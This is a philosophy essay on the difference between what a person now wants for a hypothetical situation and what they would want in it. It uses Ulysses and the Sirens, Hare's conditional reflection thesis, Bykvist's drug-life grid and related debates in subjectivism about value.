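# What we want for a situation and what we would want in it: desire, counterfactuals and subjectivism about value

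## What a person wants for a situation and what they would want in it

Philosophers who write about desire and value distinguish what a person now wants for a possible situation from what the person would want if that situation came about. The classic example is Ulysses (Odysseus) in Homer's *Odyssey*. Circe warns him about the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he longs to hear more and signals to the men to free him, but two of them bring more rope.

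Before the ship reaches the Sirens, Ulysses wants it to be the case that, if he hears their song, he stays tied up. It is also true that if he heard the song, he would want to go free. These facts do not contradict each other. Ulysses knows both, and his orders to the crew would make no sense if he did not.

With S for a situation and P for something that might happen in it, the two kinds of claim look like this:

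- I desire that, if S, P.
- If S, I would desire that P.

In "I desire that, if S, P", the "if" is part of what the person desires. The person has this desire now, whether or not S ever comes about, and we can call it a desire *about* a situation. In "If S, I would desire that P", the "if" applies to the whole sentence. This is a desire the person would have *in* the situation, and they may not have it now. Everyday English blurs the two. A woman who says "If I were dying, I'd want to know" may be expressing a wish about how her doctors should treat her or predicting what she would want if she were dying, and often she couldn't say which she meant.

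R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, set out both claims in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The first is that I now prefer, with a certain strength, that if I were in a given situation, a certain thing should happen rather than not. The second is that if I were in that situation, I would prefer, with the same strength, that it should happen. Hare distinguished the claims in order to connect them. He held that nobody can fully know what he would prefer in a situation without acquiring a matching preference now about that situation. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, calls this the conditional reflection thesis. The thesis is substantial and needs an argument, because the two claims alone don't guarantee it.

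Ordinary cases suggest that the two desires can occur together or apart. A woman going in for an operation wants the nurses to give her morphine if she wakes in pain, and she would also want it then, so she has both desires. A man at a party gives the host his car keys because he wants the host to keep them if he gets drunk. He knows that once drunk he would want them back, so he has the desire for the situation but would lack the corresponding desire in it.

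In the opposite case, someone has no interest in football but knows that after a year in his cousins' town he would want the local team to win, as everybody there does. At present he has no desire that the team should win if he moves there. He also doesn't care whether the team's socks are long or short, and wouldn't care after moving, so on that question he has neither desire.

Another difference between the drinker and the future football fan is that the drinker's two attitudes oppose each other, because when drunk he would want what he now wants the host to prevent. The football fan only moves from indifference to wanting. Lacking a desire that P is different from desiring that P not happen, and arguments about imagined lives often depend on which is true of a person.

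### Desires and their satisfaction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, the way a thing appears good, or patterns of attention or learning. The distinction between the two claims mostly holds whichever theory one picks. However, many desires about situations concern matters that nobody can affect, such as a wish that, if one had been born into a family of slaveholders, the slaves had escaped. The action-based theory has trouble accounting for these desires, and its defenders sometimes reply that they are mere wishes. To discuss imagined situations, we need a sense of "desire" broad enough to include such wishes.

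Most theories hold that people desire states of affairs, even when the grammar suggests that they desire an object. Someone who wants tea wants, roughly, to drink some tea fairly soon. This allows for desires about situations, since "I drink some tea" and "if I get drunk, the host keeps my keys" both describe states of affairs, though the second is conditional.

A *basic* desire is a desire for something for its own sake; philosophers more often say "intrinsic". Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. Her desire for snow is instrumental, and if she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Instrumental desires depend on beliefs about what leads to what, so they can change from one situation to another when only the person's beliefs change. If the skier comes to believe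 that the resort makes its own snow, she stops wanting it to snow. A change in basic desires is a change in what the person cares about. Homer does not tell us which kind of change the Sirens cause in Ulysses. Ulysses may have stopped believing Circe's warning, or he may still believe it and have stopped caring.

A desire counts as satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they feel satisfied. Heathwood makes this point explicitly about the standard forms of the theory that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, the stranger recovers, and Parfit never hears of it. His desire is satisfied, though he feels no satisfaction. Parfit thought it implausible, however, that the recovery makes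 his own life go better.

A desire about a situation can be satisfied while the person in that situation is miserable, or frustrated while she is happy. When Ulysses strains against the ropes and the crew row on, his earlier desire to stay tied is satisfied, but he is miserable. If a person now wants never to live on false hopes, a future in which false hopes make her very happy frustrates that desire.

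### Situations that include the person

"If S, I would desire that P" is a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would be true if something else were. On the usual account in philosophy, it is true when I desire that P in the possible worlds most like ours among those where S holds, a possible world being a complete way things might have been. So a claim about what someone would desire in a situation is a kind of psychological prediction, and the person it concerns can get it wrong. The football sceptic might move to his cousins' town and stay bored, but that would not count against a claim about what he now desires for life there.

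The situation S can be anything, including facts about what the person believes, enjoys and values. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives the example of wanting now to be honest and healthy, even in a future in which one has become dishonest and lazy. The imagined laziness is part of S. Hare goes further and reasons about the supposition "if I were Napoleon". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, that supposition includes Napoleon's own preferences, among them a strong one for winning the battle of Waterloo. Someone who hopes that Napoleon loses, even in the case where he himself is Napoleon, has a desire about that situation opposite to the one he would have in it.

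A person can want something for a situation in which they will have no desires. Cheops wanted a big funeral, but he could have no desires once he was dead, so he would have none then to compare with the one he had while alive. Hare allowed that one can also suppose oneself to be a stove or a mountain, but he thought the exercise idle because he could not care what happened to him if he became such a thing.

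If S can include the person's own outlook, we can describe a situation by stipulating what the person wants in it. For example, "Suppose you had come to love it" stipulates what you would want in the situation but leaves open what you now want for it.

### Subjectivism

The distinction matters most to subjectivism, the view that what is valuable, or what there is reason to do, depends on attitudes that people happen to have and might have lacked. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires, and that nothing is good simply or absolutely. Spinoza, a generation later, held that we judge a thing good because we desire it, not the other way around. Heathwood, who quotes both, notes that Spinoza may have meant value in general, while Hobbes is easier to read as talking about what is good *for* someone. A philosopher can accept subjectivism about well-being without accepting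 it about value in general, or the reverse.

Objectivists about well-being, by contrast, hold that at least some things are good or bad for us in a way that does not essentially involve our attitudes. Friendship and knowledge are the usual candidates. Subjectivists can reply that nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they look like objective goods.

Subjectivists hold that people's attitudes determine what is valuable. Since people would have different attitudes in different situations, a subjectivist has to decide whose attitudes, and in which situation, determine the value of what happens in an imagined situation. The old objection that subjectivism makes anything good wherever people want it assumes that the relevant attitudes are the ones people would have in the imagined situation.

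### A grid for imagined lives

Bykvist lays out the possibilities in a grid. Each row is a life in which the person holds attitudes, and each column is a life those attitudes are about. A positive number means the person favours the life, a negative number means they are against it, and zero means they are indifferent. To keep the grid simple, Bykvist supposes that the attitudes stay constant throughout a life and concern each life as a whole. He also leaves out lives in which the person would have no attitudes, so there is no row for Cheops after his death.

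Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you would always have to hand. Parfit expected few people to accept, and an addict of this kind might well wish to be rid of the addiction. But suppose the drug had a deeper effect, so that a person living on it would be delighted with their entire life. Without the drug, the same person finds the prospect of that life repellent. The numbers might be as follows.

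| | About the ordinary life | About the drugged life |
|---|---|---|
| **Held in the ordinary life** | 6 | −5 |
| **Held in the drugged life** | 1 | 9 |

If the person is actually living the ordinary life, the −5 is a desire about a situation, namely how this person now feels about a life on the drug. The 9 below it is a desire in that situation, or how the person would feel about the drugged life while living it. Both numbers concern the drugged life and sit in the same column, so it is easy to confuse them when somebody asks how good that life would be. The 1 is the drugged person's lukewarm view of the ordinary life.

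*Judging by actual desires* means evaluating every life by the desires the evaluator has now. This compares the scores in the top row, 6 and −5, and favours the ordinary life. *Judging by the desires held there* means evaluating each life by the desires the person would have while living it. This compares the scores on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, 6 and 9, and favours the drugged life. The ordinary life scores 6 either way, so the two methods differ only in whether they score the drugged life −5 or 9.

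Bykvist defends the diagonal as the measure of a person's well-being, partly because two natural ways of tying well-being to desire contradict each other when desires change. But he restricts his grid to attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and a liking produced by a drug might not qualify. If the drugged row were removed for that reason, the diagonal would have no number for the drugged life.

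The diagonal comparison of 6 with 9 also requires a common scale for two possible versions of the person, whereas comparing 6 with −5 requires only one person's attitudes at one point of view. If we halve both numbers in the lower row, to 0.5 and 4.5, the drugged person still favours the drugged life nine times as strongly as the ordinary one, but the diagonal comparison becomes 6 against 4.5 and favours the ordinary life. Bykvist answers that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that one could measure how far each version of the person prefers their own life to something that leaves them indifferent. That gives the two rows a shared zero, but the size of a point in each row still has to come from the everyday comparisons. If the person on the drug hated being on it, the signs alone would decide the matter, but 6 and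 9 are both positive, so the diagonal favours the drugged life only if a point means the same in both rows.

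## Distinctions that are easily confused with this one

### Time

Ulysses gives his orders before the ship reaches the Sirens, so he has his desire about the situation before he has the desire in it. This can make the contrast look like one between an earlier self and a later one. Hare had separate terms for differences in time, which Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's moral philosophy, explains with the example of a smoker. A *now-for-now* preference is one that a person has now about what happens now, such as the smoker's wish to light a cigarette. Once he has smoked it the wish is gone, but he knows that he will want another in an hour or so. That will be a *then-for-then* preference, one he has at the later time about that same time. A *now-for-then* preference is one he has now about some other time. He may prefer now to have the willpower to resist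 the next cigarette, though he is sure that he will want it. Hare used these terms to state a rule of prudence that gives then-for-then preferences priority over now-for-then ones.

A now-for-then preference is about a moment, which will arrive whatever anyone does, whereas a desire about a situation is about circumstances that may never come about. A bride who wants sunshine on Saturday has a now-for-then preference that isn't conditional on anything. A driver stuck in traffic may want it to be the case that, if he were driving an ambulance right now, the other cars would pull over. His desire is about a situation but involves no difference in time.

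Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, raised the possibility that genuine now-for-then preferences are extremely rare, and that most apparent ones are misleading expressions of some other preference. Ulysses' orders are hard to explain away this way, because he cares about where he will be when he hears the song.

Whether a desire will exist or merely would exist can matter a good deal. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He might give those later values no weight. Or he might treat all his values as mere preferences, in which case prudence would tell him to keep a path to respectability open. If instead he would acquire the later values only by inheriting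 a bank, and he will never inherit one, he will have no such future preferences to provide for. An argument that people should provide for what they will want therefore does not automatically extend to what they merely would want.

### Desires that can be cancelled

The man who gave the host his car keys in case he got drunk might stay sober all evening. It is then unclear whether his desire that the host keep the keys if he gets drunk has been satisfied. On the standard view, any desire that is not satisfied is frustrated. If he wants the proposition "either I don't get drunk or the host keeps my keys" to be true, staying sober makes it true, so his desire counts as satisfied even if the host loses the keys.

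In "Desires" (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued that some desires are neither satisfied nor frustrated but *cancelled*. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, reconstructs their argument with the example of Tom, who wants to eat and then loses the desire. If Tom eats anyway, to avoid offending his host, it seems wrong to call his earlier desire satisfied. If he goes to bed without eating, it seems just as wrong to call it frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley concluded that a desire relates a person to two propositions, the object of the desire and a condition, and that the desire no longer applies when the condition fails. They compared this to a conditional bet, which is off if its condition is not met. On their view, an unconditional desire also has a condition, but a trivial one that always holds.

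So if the man stays sober, his desire about what happens if he gets drunk is cancelled. The desire he would have had when drunk, to get the keys back, is not cancelled, because he never had it. McDaniel and Bradley's account concerns what happens to a desire when its condition fails, whereas the difference between wanting something for a situation and wanting it in the situation matters mainly when we suppose that the situation obtains.

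An unconditional desire that is thwarted or outweighed is easily mistaken for a conditional desire that has been cancelled. In *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the article, Richard Chappell considered someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar. He thought this person more plausibly has an unconditional desire for tea and sugar, which is thwarted if there is no sugar. His test is whether missing out is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view. He also rejected McDaniel and Bradley's suggestion that wanting Bob to be happy is conditional on Bob's happiness not costing a billion lives. Someone who learned of the cost would still want Bob to be happy and lament his unhappiness, but would want even more to prevent the deaths. Bradley agreed in the comments that Chappell's account of this case was better.

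Chappell was less sure how a conditional desire differs from a mere preference between two ways the situation could turn out. Someone with no desire for chocolate may still prefer craving it and getting some to craving it and going without. Bradley answered that a desire is "warmer" than a preference and has more pull, like an urge. Hare's claim about what one now wants for a situation requires only a preference that a thing happen *rather than not*. A healthy person with no urge to die can prefer a quick death to a slow one for the case in which they have a fatal and very painful disease. In the broad sense of "desire" that we need for imagined situations, this person has a desire about that case.

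### Desires conditional on their own persistence

Tom's desire to eat seems to depend on his still wanting to eat. Parfit called such desires implicitly conditional on their own persistence. If someone now wants to swim when the moon rises, they may want to do so only if they still want to swim then. Many such desires are for things we expect to satisfy us, and these things would no longer do so once the desire had gone.

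Other desires are not conditional on our still having them later. Parfit imagines a stranger on a train telling him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later came to want something else. In another example, he works and pays for fifty years to save Venice. If he asked himself whether he wants the city saved, partly by his own efforts, even if he one day stops caring about it, he would say yes. The moonlight swimmer would say no to the same sort of question.

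Bykvist describes a person who now wants to be honest even in a future in which they have become dishonest. Suppose that this person will stop caring about honesty, and that the swimmer will lose interest in swimming by moonrise. Neither will then want what they want now. But the swimmer has no desire now to swim on a night when she doesn't feel like it, while the other person does now want to be honest in the future in which they have stopped caring. Bykvist thinks that ideals characteristically do not depend on their own persistence. A bachelor may want to marry only if he would still favour being married once he was, and so lose interest if he learns that he wouldn't, whereas a bachelor who thinks marriage sacred may still want to marry after learning the same thing.

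Making a present desire conditional on its own persistence can stop it from applying to some situations, but it cannot create a new desire. Even if all the football sceptic's desires were conditional in this way, that would not make him now want the local team to win in the life in which he had become a fan.

Shaw thinks we can explain Tom's case without cancelled desires, because "satisfied" has more than one meaning. It can mean that what the person wanted is true, or that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. A pill that erased hunger would end it without satisfying it, while someone with an insatiable appetite can eat and stay hungry. When Tom eats out of politeness, what he wanted has come true, but eating cannot end his hunger in the normal way because the hunger is already over. This explanation works well for appetites that have passed, but it does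 not obviously help with the car keys, since the man who stays sober may, until he leaves the party, still want the host to keep them if he gets drunk.

### Desires about desires

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Parfit mentions desires that we wish we did not have, and quotes David Hume's regret at his tendency to care more about what is near than about what is remote. But a desire about a situation is a desire for something to happen in it, and what we want to happen need not be that we have, or lack, some desire.

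A desire about a situation can oppose the desire we would have in it without being a second-order desire. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the song and stay tied up, although he would want to be released while hearing it. He does not ask to be spared that longing, so he has no second-order desire against it. The smoker's wish for willpower is closer to a second-order desire, but it too concerns what he does when he craves a cigarette, whereas a wish never to crave one would be second-order.

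A second-order desire can also conflict with a desire about a situation. A woman may wish she never wanted another cigarette, but also want somebody outside to have a packet if the craving comes on during a long funeral. Her second-order desire is not to have the craving, while her desire about the situation is that the craving be satisfied if she has it. David Lewis analysed valuing something as desiring to desire it, and on that account only her second-order desire would be a candidate for showing what she values.

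An attitude to a whole life can include both kinds of desire. The person who scores the drugged life at −5 may dislike the thought of taking the drug every morning, and may also dislike the thought of becoming someone who is delighted to take it. The second dislike is an objection to having a certain desire, and the single score does not separate it from the first.

### Forecasts and the phrase "would want"

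A forecast of one's desires is a belief about what one will or would want, and it can be false. *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who wants apples today and would want oranges tomorrow, but falsely believes they would want apples tomorrow. Suppose this person now wants tomorrow's food to be whatever they feel like eating then. That is a desire about tomorrow, and they may frustrate it by stocking up on apples because of the mistaken forecast.

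Someone who buys apples for tomorrow because they expect to feel like eating them would change what they buy if that prediction were corrected, because they want the apples only as a means to eating what they will feel like. Other desires about a situation can stay the same when a prediction is corrected. A man at a party wants the host to keep his keys if he gets drunk, though he believes that when drunk he would want them back. If a friend convinces him that drink only makes him sleepy, he may still want the host to keep the keys if he gets drunk.

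"In that situation I'd want P" can express either a forecast or a present desire because of how English uses "would". Speakers put "would" before the main verb to show that they are talking about an imagined case. Here the main verb is "want", so "would" goes before it even when the speaker is imagining only the thing wanted and not a change in their desires. People also use "would" to soften a present desire, as in "I'd like a coffee".

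Sometimes the rest of the sentence makes clear what "I'd want" means. "If I were in a permanent coma, I'd want the doctors to switch off the machine" must express a present desire if people in such comas have no desires. "If I were drunk I'd want my keys back, so don't listen to me" is a prediction, and the speaker now wants the opposite. The woman who says what she'd want if she were dying could say more clearly either "I want them to tell me if I'm ever dying" or "I expect that if I were dying I would want to know".

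Work in the philosophy of language gives some support to the idea that an if-sentence can express a present preference about a supposed case. Charlow (2014), in *Conditional preferences and practical conditionals*, examines the thesis that "if A, ought B" expresses how preferable B is given A. He analyses such sentences in terms of what someone plans, desires or prefers when a supposition changes their information. But he is discussing "ought" in indicative conditionals, and an account of "would want" would also have to explain the forecasting use.

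### Two meanings of "actualist"

Many writers on well-being call a theory "actualist" if it counts the desires people really have rather than idealized desires, the ones they would have with full information and clear thinking. Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses Peter Sandøe's example of someone who won't give blood for fear of getting AIDS. Sandøe thought this person would no longer resist if they knew how blood donation works in Denmark. The desire not to give blood is therefore one of their actual desires but not one of their idealized desires.

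Bykvist uses the word "actualist" differently. On his actualist account of well-being, a person's life in some possible world is good for them if and only if they favour that life *in the actual world*. This makes the person's actual desires the standard, whether or not those desires are well informed.

The two senses of "actualism" can lead to opposite verdicts on the drugged life. Suppose someone is actually living the ordinary life. A theory that is actualist only in rejecting idealization can give the drugged life a score of 9, because that is how the person would feel about it while living it, however badly informed they were. Bykvist's actualist view gives it −5, because that is how the person feels about it now. A theory can also be actualist only in the second sense, by scoring every life according to what the person would want for it now if they were fully informed.

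Bykvist's definition also leaves open what "actual" refers to. If it refers to whichever life the person ends up living, the drugged life would be the actual one for a person who took the drug, and it would score 9. If it refers rigidly to the world we are in, the drugged life still scores −5 even when we ask what would be true if the person had taken the drug.

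## Does knowing what you would want commit you to wanting it now?

In the grid for the drug case, a person living the ordinary life scores the drugged life at −5 but would score it at 9 if they were living that life instead. Hare thought nobody could fully know this and still have only the desire that the −5 represents. If he was right, well-informed people cannot treat what they would want in an imagined situation as just another fact about that situation.

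Allan Gibbard gave the principle its usual name, conditional reflection, in a 1988 essay on Hare. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, formulates it as the claim that a person who fully knows what they would prefer in some hypothetical case must now have a matching preference about that case, with the same sign (for or against) and the same strength. Someone who knows how desperate for water they would be if they were lost in a desert does not satisfy the principle if they only mildly hope that there would be some.

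Hare regarded conditional reflection as a conceptual truth, not a discovery about human sympathy. He inferred that anyone who lacks the matching preference does not fully know what they would prefer. But people can acquire the matching preference and keep the ones they already had. If Ulysses fully knew how the song would affect him, he would now want to go free in the case where he hears it. He could also want, more strongly, to stay tied in that case. So his orders to the crew do not refute Hare. A counterexample would have to be someone who fully knows what they would want but has no matching desire, or only a faint one.

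### Hare's grounds for the principle

Hare's argument starts with suffering, which he distinguished from pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can be indifferent to a slight pain, or to any pain after a prefrontal lobotomy, whereas to suffer is partly to want the suffering to stop. To know what someone's suffering is like, then, we have to know what it is like to want it to stop, and Hare thought that we could not know this and remain unmoved. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, quotes his remark that we can utter the words "I shall be desiring not to be being whipped" without really thinking what it would be like. To think about it properly, Hare held, we must want not to be whipped if we are ever in that situation. He thought we learn what other people prefer mostly by analogy with ourselves, and not by imagination, which often misleads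 us. But once we have this information and represent it to ourselves fully, he claimed, we also have the preference.

This is plausible for a whipping, but many preferences have no particular feel. A woman may have a settled preference that her books go to the village library when she dies, and it may show only in her will. Someone else can know all about this preference, though it contains no experience for them to reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hare nevertheless wrote about preferences in general as if we had to feel their intensity to represent them.

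Even when a desire has a strong feel, imagining it is not obviously the same as having it. A former smoker may remember the craving exactly, and even feel a little of it again, without now wanting to have a cigarette if the craving returns. Hare could reply that the former smoker does want this but wants more strongly not to smoke, or that the former smoker does not fully represent the craving. If Hare gives the second answer every time, "fully know" comes to mean whatever kind of knowledge brings the desire with it, and the principle is true by definition. He would then need to explain why a careful moral thinker must have that kind of knowledge and not merely an accurate understanding of what people want. Hare says he means "know" in the sense that moral thinking demands, but a critic would dispute that moral thinking demands knowledge that brings the desire with it.

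Hare also argued that the word "I" is partly prescriptive: we use it to express preferences as well as to pick somebody out. On his view, when I think of the person who is about to go to the dentist as myself, I already prefer that this person should not suffer. Hare thought that the word has hardly any other fixed content. People would understand a sign on a stove reading "I am hot", for example. "If Jones were in Smith's precise situation" may involve a contradiction, because the name "Jones" implies some of Jones's characteristics, but Jones can say "if I were in Smith's precise situation" without contradicting himself.

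Hare's evidence about "I" seems too weak for the principle he wanted, which requires my present preferences about a situation to be as strong as those I know I would have in it. He wrote that by calling a person "I" we express "considerably greater concern" for the satisfaction of that person's preferences than for other people's. But I can care more about my own future preferences than about a stranger's and still care about some of them much less than I will when I have them.

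Rønnow-Rasmussen adds an objection from Hare's own philosophy of language. John Searle had pointed out that "good" does not seem to commend anything in a sentence such as "If this is good, then so-and-so". Hare agreed that someone who says this is not prescribing. But "If I were in that situation, I would prefer that x should happen" is also hypothetical, so by Hare's own account someone who entertains it is not prescribing either. Rønnow-Rasmussen also takes up Ingmar Persson's idea that even if "I" has a prescriptive part, we could drop that part and use a purely descriptive "I". Hare himself had recommended this treatment for other words that mix description with evaluation. Someone who used this "I" to think about their possible situations would know just as much about what they would want in them, but no preference would follow from the word's meaning.

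### The bicycle and the waiting students

Hare needed conditional reflection for his argument that moral thinking leads to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, counting each according to its strength. One of his two other main premises was that moral judgements are prescriptive, so that anyone who sincerely judges that something ought to happen wants it to happen. The other was that they are universalizable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one situation must make the same judgement about any situation that differs only in who is in which role. If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must also prescribe that it should happen to me if I were in your place, with your desires.

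Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with a teacher who has agreed to meet two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time. The secretary phones him at home to say they are already waiting. It is a beautiful day, and he would much rather cycle in than drive. His preference for cycling has a strength of +4, John's preference against it is −3 and Mary's is −2. If we assume, as Hare did, that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, the total is −1 and the teacher should take the car.

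Hare's thinker reaches the same answer without adding up other people's preferences. The teacher imagines being John, with John's dislike of waiting, and realizes that he would then oppose the bicycle with a strength of 3. By conditional reflection, he now has a preference of −3 about the case in which he is John. In the same way, he acquires a preference of −2 about the case in which he is Mary. All three preferences are now his own, and Hare thought that he could weigh them as he would weigh any others. If my own bicycle is in the way of my car, and moving it is less trouble than not being able to park, I move it. Hare saw no reason to treat someone else's bicycle differently once I have acquired a preference that matches its owner's.

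However, the teacher's three preferences are about different situations, so they do not conflict. If he cycles to work, he satisfies his preference about the actual situation and frustrates neither of the others, because he is not John or Mary. Rabinowicz calls this the *no-conflict problem* and credits Persson and G. F. Schueler with pointing it out. Because moral judgements are universalizable, the teacher must still find a single prescription for all three situations. But he could do that without weighing his preference for cycling against both students' preferences at once. He could extend it first to the case in which he is John, where +4 outweighs −3, and then to the case in which he is Mary, where +4 outweighs −2.

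Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair in which the teacher replaces his initial profile, (+4, −3, −2), with a uniform one, (x, x, x), changing it as little as possible. If we measure the change in the ordinary geometrical way, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, the smallest change is to the average, which here is −1/3, so he drives. Other measures can give other answers. With the profile (+6, 0, −3), the average is +1, but if we add up the absolute differences instead, the nearest uniform profile is (0, 0, 0), and it would still be (0, 0, 0) if the 6 were 600. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a way of favouring fairness. Rabinowicz admits that he does not know why such a measure should lead to utilitarianism, which gives fairness no weight. He also considers Daniel Elstein's suggestion that the teacher should universalize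 each preference separately, as one consideration among others. All three would then apply in every situation and add up to −1. On either proposal, the teacher has the −3 and the −2 to begin with only if conditional reflection is true.

Zeno Vendler, another philosopher of language, thought there was no such problem to repair. He argued that when I imagine being you, I look at the same situation from another perspective rather than imagining a different situation, so the preferences do conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this would undermine conditional reflection itself. He takes that principle to express people's concern for themselves in whatever circumstances they might be in. If that concern is for the particular person I am, it doesn't apply when I merely switch to somebody else's perspective.

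### Desires that one would not endorse

Rabinowicz contrasts the students' reasonable wish not to be kept waiting with the desires of a sadist. If I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain. I can know this without now wanting myself to cause pain in that situation, because I judge the sadist's desire to be corrupt.

A defender of Hare could reply that I do have a matching desire but that my horror of cruelty outweighs it. An outweighed desire normally leaves some sense of loss when it goes unsatisfied. The reply is believable for Ulysses, who may regret, even before he hears the song, that he will have to miss the rest of it. But many people who imagine being a sadist feel no such regret about the victim's escape. They may pity the frustrated sadist, but this pity is a wish that the sadist not feel bad, which would be satisfied just as well if the sadist lost interest in hurting people.

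Hare might also object that I am relying on my moral convictions. He distinguished intuitive moral thinking, which uses the principles we grew up with, from critical thinking, which tests those principles and so may not appeal to them. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith imagined Socrates deciding to drink the hemlock because he believes it to be the virtuous course. Socrates knows that in his friends' position he would want Socrates not to drink it, but this does not move him, because he thinks he would then be less alert to what makes the act virtuous. Rønnow-Rasmussen uses Hare's distinction to reply that Socrates may not bring in this conviction at the critical level, and that if conditional reflection is true he will acquire his friends' preference anyway. That is a fair account of Hare's method, but it assumes that conditional reflection is true. The sadist is a counterexample to conditional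 reflection because I lack the desire that it predicts, and forbidding me to appeal to my convictions in an argument does not give me that desire.

Prescriptions can raise the same difficulty when they rest on a false belief or on a value that the thinker rejects. Suppose a man wants a prisoner hanged because he believes the prisoner murdered his brother. A woman who has read the police file knows that somebody else did it. The man's neighbour correctly believes that the prisoner stole a horse, and wants him hanged because he thinks thieves deserve to die. The woman thinks they don't. If Hare's principle applies without restriction, then once she fully knows what she would prescribe in either man's place, she must now prescribe that the prisoner should hang in the case where she is in that man's place.

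Hare proposed to count only the desires that would survive what the American philosopher Richard Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people expose their desires to logic and the facts. This was his answer to the brother's case, since the brother's wish would not survive exposure to the police file. The neighbour's wish might survive, and Hare said we should give even bizarre preferences equal weight if they do, because they matter to the people who have them.

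Daskal is uneasy about combining cognitive psychotherapy with conditional reflection, and the brother's case suggests one reason. If the woman imagines being the brother, with his beliefs and his grief, she imagines wanting the prisoner dead. Hare's argument from knowledge would show at most that she has a matching preference. It would not show that she has a preference matching what the brother would want after reading the file, since in the situation she imagines he has not read it.

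Daskal therefore restricts the principle. Thinkers have to reflect only what they would prescribe in the other person's place without what they now regard as errors of fact or value. So the woman need not prescribe the hanging for either case. But the restriction does not let thinkers ignore people merely for disagreeing with them. Daskal points out that some people fail to recognize their own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned them. A thinker who believes this about someone may have to reflect prescriptions that give that person's interests more weight than the person does. And the teacher still has to reckon with John and Mary, because he has no reason to think they are mistaken.

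Under this restriction, informed people may reach incompatible judgements, which Hare had hoped to rule out. He imagined "archangels", beings with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no partiality to themselves. Sobel explains in *'Objective Prescriptions', A Possible 'Patch' for Universal Prescriptivism* that, according to the argument of *Moral Thinking*, archangels would never disagree in their moral judgements. Hare did not believe in moral facts, but he later used this kind of agreement to explain how prescriptions could be objective, in the sense that any rational thinker who has the non-moral facts must accept them. Suppose that two thinkers know everything about the horse thief and the neighbour, but only one believes in retribution. Using Daskal's principle, the believer in retribution reflects the neighbour's prescription, and the other thinker corrects it. They may reach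 opposite judgements about the hanging although neither has made a mistake in logic or about the non-moral facts. Daskal accepts that the restricted argument does not establish utilitarianism on its own, but he holds that it still puts important constraints on moral judgements and could form part of a larger argument for utilitarian conclusions.

Daskal restricts the principle only for prescriptions and leaves open whether Hare's version is true of preferences. He is unsure whether people can take the same critical distance from a preference as from a moral prescription. It is easy to think "in his place I would say that thieves should hang, and I would be wrong", but it is less clear that one can fully grasp a preference and stay detached from it. Hare thought one cannot, and because he regarded prescriptions as expressions of preferences, he applied conditional reflection equally to both.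 But the sadist's wish to hurt people is an ordinary preference, and most of us seem able to stay detached from it. We find it much harder to stay detached from the wish not to be whipped. Conditional reflection looks most plausible for aversions to one's own suffering, and much less plausible for desires about what happens to others.

### A norm of rationality, and the comparison with belief

Rabinowicz suggests that we might read conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality rather than a conceptual truth. It would then describe people who are ideally "self-integrated and self-confident", and someone who lacked a matching preference could still fully know what they would want. This removes the problem with the meaning of "know". But it does not solve the case of the sadist, because a person who refuses to side with a cruel version of themselves does not seem irrational. Even as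 a requirement of rationality, the principle would need an exception for selves we have reason to distrust.

Philosophers who study belief have had a similar debate about the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If P₁ is a person's degree of confidence now and P₂ is their degree of confidence later, the principle is

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x.

That is, on the supposition that I will later be 90 per cent confident of something, I should now be 90 per cent confident of it. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. It is often good advice, because people usually know more later, but it fails when they expect to become less reasonable. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, imagines someone who knows that a blow to the head tomorrow will make them believe that the Earth is flat. They should not start believing it today. According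 to van Fraassen (1995), most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresees a period when his judgement will be impaired.

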